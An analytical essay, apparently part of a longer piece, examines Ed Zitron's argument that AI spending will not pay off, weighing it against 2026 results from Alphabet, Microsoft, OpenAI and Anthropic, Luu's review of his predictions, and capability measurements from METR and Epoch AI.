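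*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) found that clicks on Google ads rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and advertisers paid 4% more per click. Together, these increases match the 12% growth in search revenue, so most of the growth came from more clicks. Pichai said AI investments were driving searches, which were growing at their fastest rate in five years. As in 2019, though, more searches do not necessarily mean better answers.

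Zitron's possible reply doesn't fit Alphabet as a whole well. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose by 103% to $30.7 billion, mainly because businesses wanted computing for AI, and the increase supplied about three-fifths of the company's growth. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew by 48% to $33.2 billion and supplied nearly three-quarters of Microsoft's growth. Although cloud computing is an old category, the demand for AI is new. Zitron wrote in 2024 that generative AI "just isn't a hyper-growth market", but it has become one for the companies that rent out the computers, at least as long as their customers can pay.

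### Alarm at a growing company

These figures can still be consistent with desperation if it means falling short of what investors expect, as Dischler feared in 2019. In October 2026 Alphabet reported 25% growth, and its shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading, erasing over $280 billion of market value. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, links the fall to worries about search, whose growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% and then to 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected.

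Investors also worried about Alphabet's cash. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $9.1 billion, and in June it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares to pay for its AI construction. The analyst Luke Lango thought investors were punishing Alphabet for this. Its shares had risen by more than 6% when it raised its spending forecast in April, according to Capital Brief, but search was then growing by 19%. Two reactions aren't enough to show which worry matters more, but they suggest that investors care how a company pays for its growth, which Zitron denied in his 2023 essay.

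This version of the claim is also hard to refute, since a company can disappoint investors at any rate of growth. The timing partly supports Zitron, because executives choosing a strategy in the winter of 2022 had good reason to worry about growth. When OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, Google's growth had dropped below 1% and Meta's shares had just collapsed. But the slump was over by the time of Zitron's talk, and the companies went on to spend much more.

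### What the spending is for

Alphabet's capital expenditure, mainly on data centers and chips, was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 40% of its revenue, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Gerut reports that it should reach $200 billion for the year and $300 billion in 2027. Rijo found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's accounts, some running past 2031. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the quarter, or 54% of its revenue, and forecasts $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) describes a similar acceleration at Microsoft.

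To explain the spending, Pichai points to searches and cloud customers, while Zuckerberg, in Meta's third-quarter results, describes the goal as "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone".

Customer demand explains much of the spending on data centers. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet's backlog of signed cloud contracts nearly doubled from the quarter before, to more than $460 billion. Microsoft's backlog of commercial contracts, which covers more than AI, had reached $677 billion by September, up 73% in a year. Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion, so it was not selling the computing at a loss. But demand for rented AI computing doesn't show that consumers want AI features such as an image generator in a television. Pichai says that the Gemini app has a billion users, which is better evidence of consumer demand, although Google can put an app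 in front of many people who never looked for it.

Fear of a rival explains Google's behavior better than exhausted markets do. In the 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta called generative AI perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search. He found that Google had sped up the launch of its chatbot, Bard, so that it would come one day before Microsoft announced its own. When he chose remedies for Google's monopoly a year later, he considered the AI market "highly competitive" and found that Google's models had no distinct advantage, Tech Policy Press reports. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) quotes him as writing that generative AI "changed the course of this case". The technology was one reason he did not break up Google.

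Even if Google had given up on growth, as Zitron would like, it would still have had to respond to ChatGPT, because a chatbot that answers people's questions can take away Google's existing searches. Gerut quotes a portfolio manager who described investors' fear as "AI cannibalizing the franchise". Competition can also explain the hurried launches and the advice about glue, since a company racing a rival has less time for testing. This casts some doubt on the view that more competition would cure the rot, at least in the short run.

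Zitron has also offered imitation as an explanation. He told AdExchanger that the metaverse showed the industry to be "a bunch of followers", and in 2026 he described many companies copying Meta's AI glasses. The chief executives in IBM's survey who bought technology for fear of falling behind fit this account. But a company can imitate others while its existing business is thriving, so imitation does not show that growth has run out.

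Executives' belief in the technology is harder to separate from their need for a growth story, because either could lead them to say the same things in public. The metaverse offers a partial test. Zitron said that Microsoft's metaverse products amounted to its Teams software, as one might expect if the company mainly wanted something to tell investors. Meta lost tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, which is harder to explain that way. Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's votes, and the company's planned new class of non-voting shares will leave his control intact. He is therefore freer than most chief executives to ignore investors, yet Meta spends a larger share of its revenue on AI infrastructure than Alphabet does. This suggests belief more than pressure from shareholders, although Zuckerberg did cut jobs after the share price fell in 2022.

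## Zitron's case that AI will not pay, and his record of predictions

Zitron thinks technology companies will not recover the large sums they are spending on AI. His 2026 essays treat as one three questions that can have different answers: whether the tools are useful, whether anyone can sell them at a profit, and whether investors have paid too much for the companies involved.

### The bill for the boom

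*AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026), published in June, argues that AI needs revenue of at least $3 trillion by the end of 2030 to keep going. Zitron starts with construction costs. The research firm Sightline Climate had counted 190 gigawatts of planned data centers, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had put the cost at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. Zitron gives the total as $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but 190 gigawatts at Huang's figures would cost $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion.

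Each total is the cost of everything developers have announced, whether or not they have agreed to spend the money. Zitron estimates that lenders provide barely $250 billion a year for data centers, and says they would have to provide $500 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even at that pace, they would lend only about $2.3 trillion to $4.5 trillion by the end of 2030. Unless the companies covered the rest with profits and share sales, most of the 190 gigawatts would never be built. That brings the likely cost much closer to the $3 trillion in a Bloomberg article, a figure Zitron called incorrect.

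His point about dependence on a few buyers is stronger. Nvidia gets 54% of its revenue from three customers, which he believes are Taiwanese manufacturers that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Meta. The cloud companies need AI developers to rent the machines. By June, Zitron had counted $375 billion of computing commitments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He argued that Anthropic could pay only if it met its forecast of $174 billion in annual revenue by 2029.

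Money in this chain can also return to the company it came from. Google invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic rents computers from Google. If Anthropic pays the rent with investors' money, Google is funding some of its own cloud growth.

*The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026), published in August, concedes more about the technology than Zitron's reputation suggests. He writes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be useful for speeding up small units of work. He objects to their cost, which he puts at more than a trillion dollars of capital expenditure plus tens of billions for training. He tells critics who say he never uses the tools that he does, and that one recently took half an hour to sort out his son's Minecraft add-on.

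### What the accounts show

Zitron's best evidence of losses is his own reporting. In June 2026 he published details of OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. His *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* gives the net loss as about $38.5 billion, up from $5.1 billion in 2024. The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026) adds that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Its bill from Microsoft alone was $17 billion, more than its revenue.

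The eightfold increase in the headline overstates how fast the business deteriorated, because the net loss includes charges on top of operating costs. By the same accounts, OpenAI's operating loss grew to about 2.4 times its 2024 level of $8.7 billion, while revenue grew to 3.5 times its 2024 level. OpenAI spent $3.35 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025, when investors were still covering most of its spending.

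OpenAI's revenue has grown since. In September 2026 the company said it was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). That is about $3.3 billion a month, three times the 2025 average. Anthropic's equivalent figure was $65 billion, but the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. The accounting method affects reported revenue but not profit, and revenue alone cannot show whether OpenAI's losses have shrunk.

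Anthropic's finances are easier to check because it published a prospectus before listing its shares. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results. The table takes the filing's figures from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars, and some first-half figures were calculated from the published ones by subtraction or division.

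| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

The bottom row fits Zitron's case, since Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in a quarter and the company still returned to a loss. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing expense is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic needed the machines. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the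 second and third quarters.

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is much less serious than it looks, because almost all of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. These notes became more expensive on paper as the company's value rose. Operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over nine months, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the first version of the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Customers rather than investors were therefore covering Anthropic's computing bill in 2026, which was not true of OpenAI in 2025. Some of those customers may be start-ups spending venture capital, which would be a less secure source of revenue.

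The future commitments in the filing make Zitron's case stronger than his own argument did. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and some of it as late as 2045. It owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and roughly $116 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. Its revenue would have to grow by just under 40% a year to reach $174 billion in 2029. That does not look outlandish after a quarter of 47% growth, and Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. But it would still owe the money if its customers stopped increasing their spending.

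### Zitron's doubts about Anthropic's revenue

Before the prospectus, Zitron suspected that Anthropic's revenue was smaller than it appeared. When Jon Bateman, who interviewed him for Carnegie Endowment's *AI's biggest skeptic sees a bubble*, suggested that Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, Zitron called that a myth because the company did not break down its revenue by customer. He was right that outsiders lacked the figures, but the company has since published them, and they contradict his claim. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026, and the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months.

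He had also tried to calculate the 2025 total himself. Zitron (2025) explained in an earlier newsletter that a company announcing annualized revenue of $12 billion is claiming about $1 billion a month, so a series of announcements gives a rough total for the year. His total was $3.6 billion, and he found it suspicious that reported revenue was higher.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, checked the dates. Luu quotes his findings that the spreadsheet left out 1–10 February, counted 1–10 March twice, treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one, and skipped the rest of October. Another reader noticed that it included a 30 February. The discrepancy disappeared once Lee fixed the errors.

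The autumn errors left out about 41 days of revenue, when the annualized rate was between the $5 billion reported in July and the $9 billion of late December. The omitted revenue was therefore an estimated $0.6 billion to $1.0 billion. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to its prospectus, so the missing days account for more than half of the gap and possibly all of it.

In May 2026, Zitron was still questioning Anthropic's revenue totals. *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* contrasted press reports of about $4.5 billion for 2025 with a March 2026 court filing in which Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, put revenue at "exceeding $5 billion to date". Zitron found the two figures hard to reconcile, and they do look odd together, because Anthropic was by then claiming well over $1 billion a month.

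The prospectus suggests that Rao was giving a minimum. By 9 March, about three-quarters of the first quarter had passed. Even if only half of that quarter's revenue had arrived by then, the total since the start of 2025 would have been about $7 billion. Rao's statement was accurate but uninformative, and Zitron had reason to ask about it. At the end of May, Willison (2026) wondered whether Zitron would reconsider now that the annualized figure had reached $47 billion. Second-quarter revenue turned out to be $11.6 billion, or $46 billion annualized.

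### Luu's review of the predictions

Luu's 2026 review is the most thorough attack on Zitron's forecasts. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without requesting good or bad ones, and read or skimmed the posts they came from. He then removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could disprove, or that were almost certain to come true. He concludes that Zitron has been wrong on roughly every prediction whose date has passed, and that Zitron's reasoning is even worse than his record.

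In his review, Luu calls Zitron's work nonsense and compares him to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who repeatedly predicted famines that didn't happen. But he acknowledges that he started the project after four hours' sleep and expects the review to contain errors. He corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Because ChatGPT compiled the list, it may also over-represent striking claims, which are more likely to be wrong. The individual cases are therefore better evidence than Luu's overall verdict.

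Google forecast that Gemini, its chatbot, would have 500 million users by the end of the year. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named Pichai as that person. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu also relays an objection from Dennis Snell, who noted that Zitron had accused Google of pushing AI into everything, and that a company doing so should easily find 500 million users.

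Zitron also said that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was dying and would sell at a fire-sale price, and that even $10 billion was implausible. It sold for $60 billion in 2026, as Luu notes in a passage reproduced in Tsai's *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026). Zitron was badly wrong about what a buyer would pay. The sale price doesn't show whether the buyer got its money's worth, though, and someone who believes in a bubble would expect extravagant prices.

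Asked when the AI bubble would pop, Zitron answered, "No later than Q2 2026". That quarter ended in June, and in November Zitron acknowledged in *Premium: Bursting Bubbles* (Zitron, 2026) that the bubble "is yet to burst", though he thought it was well on the way. Luu observes that Zitron has lately attached fewer dates to his predictions. Zitron once explained that it was more useful to describe the conditions under which the bubble would pop. Conditions can be more informative than a date, provided they are specific enough that the prediction could be proved wrong.

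Luu left one well-known prediction out of the scoring. A Reddit user had listed Zitron as predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which it did raise. Luu did not score the prediction because OpenAI itself expected its costs to exceed its revenue, and a company in that position must find money or fail.

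The usual way of scoring forecasts explains the decision. The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 99.9% forecast that comes true adds 0.000001, while a 99% forecast that fails adds 0.98. Anyone could therefore hide a few terrible forecasts among hundreds of safe ones. Leaving out the safe ones is reasonable, but Luu then has to guess at the probabilities. He infers near-certainty from Zitron's tone, and a polemicist's exaggeration is a poor substitute for a number.

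Zitron answers such criticism partly by complaining about double standards. In *Bursting Bubbles* he objects to the saying that being early is the same as being wrong, and writes that people who promote the boom rarely say who will win or when. He also argues that the big cloud companies credit AI for their growth without stating how much money it makes. The last point is fair, because cloud revenue mixes AI with older services. But other people's vagueness does not make a dated forecast correct. Elsewhere he has attributed his critics' hostility to discomfort with his emotional style and envy of thorough work, though the spreadsheet weakens his claim to thoroughness.

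### Whether the models stopped improving

Much of Zitron's financial case once rested on the claim that AI would not and could not get much better. In March 2024 he asked whether the world had reached "Peak AI". The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* says he had good evidence at the time that businesses were hardly using the technology, and that he argued it would have to improve greatly to pay. He repeatedly predicted that it wouldn't, and in January 2026 he was still saying that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

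That is false. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

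A 50% success rate is also consistent with Zitron's complaint that nobody can trust these tools to get things right every time. Someone who delegates three-day jobs and gets usable results half the time still has to work out which results are usable. Zitron's advice to use AI for small units of work therefore makes sense, although the units have become much larger.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on work that is harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also from November 2026, its staff graded the models by hand on tasks from their own jobs. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. Yet two Claude models matched a contractor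 at analysing a data center, and plenty of paid work does not require Epoch's standard.

Evidence from the whole economy is weaker still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3%, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of using them. AI tools can save a programmer hours without yet showing up in national figures, especially if companies are still learning where to use them. But after nearly four years, Furman's assessment gives some reason to doubt the people who promised a transformed economy.

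Revenue does not show whether AI is worth what customers pay for it. Willison repeats an anecdote from Axios about a company that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits for employees. That spending counts as revenue whether or not the employees produced anything worth the price.

### What a crash would settle

A useful product can be a bad business. If several companies sell models that do much the same job, competition will push prices down and customers will keep most of the benefit. A commenter quoted by Tsai makes this case in support of Zitron, expecting heavy users to move to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. Cursor has already built one of its models on a Chinese model of this kind. This argument doesn't require Zitron to deny that the tools work, and it is better than his claim that they had stopped improving.

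A profitable business can also be a bad investment, because much of a share's price depends on expected growth. If investors who require a 10% return lower their growth forecast from 7% to 5%, the share loses 40% of its value. In the dot-com crash, Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value while its retail business kept growing.

This is why a crash would show that investors had paid too much, but not that the tools were useless or that nobody could sell them at a profit. The same caution applies to a boom. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even as US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Investors' eagerness does not show that the company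 can pay for $895 billion of computing.

A crash could still bankrupt a developer that, like OpenAI in 2025, depends on new investment, even if customers valued its product. Luu argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, the existing models would keep changing how people work, and other companies would earn the money. Zitron could then claim to have been right about the bubble despite having been wrong about the models.
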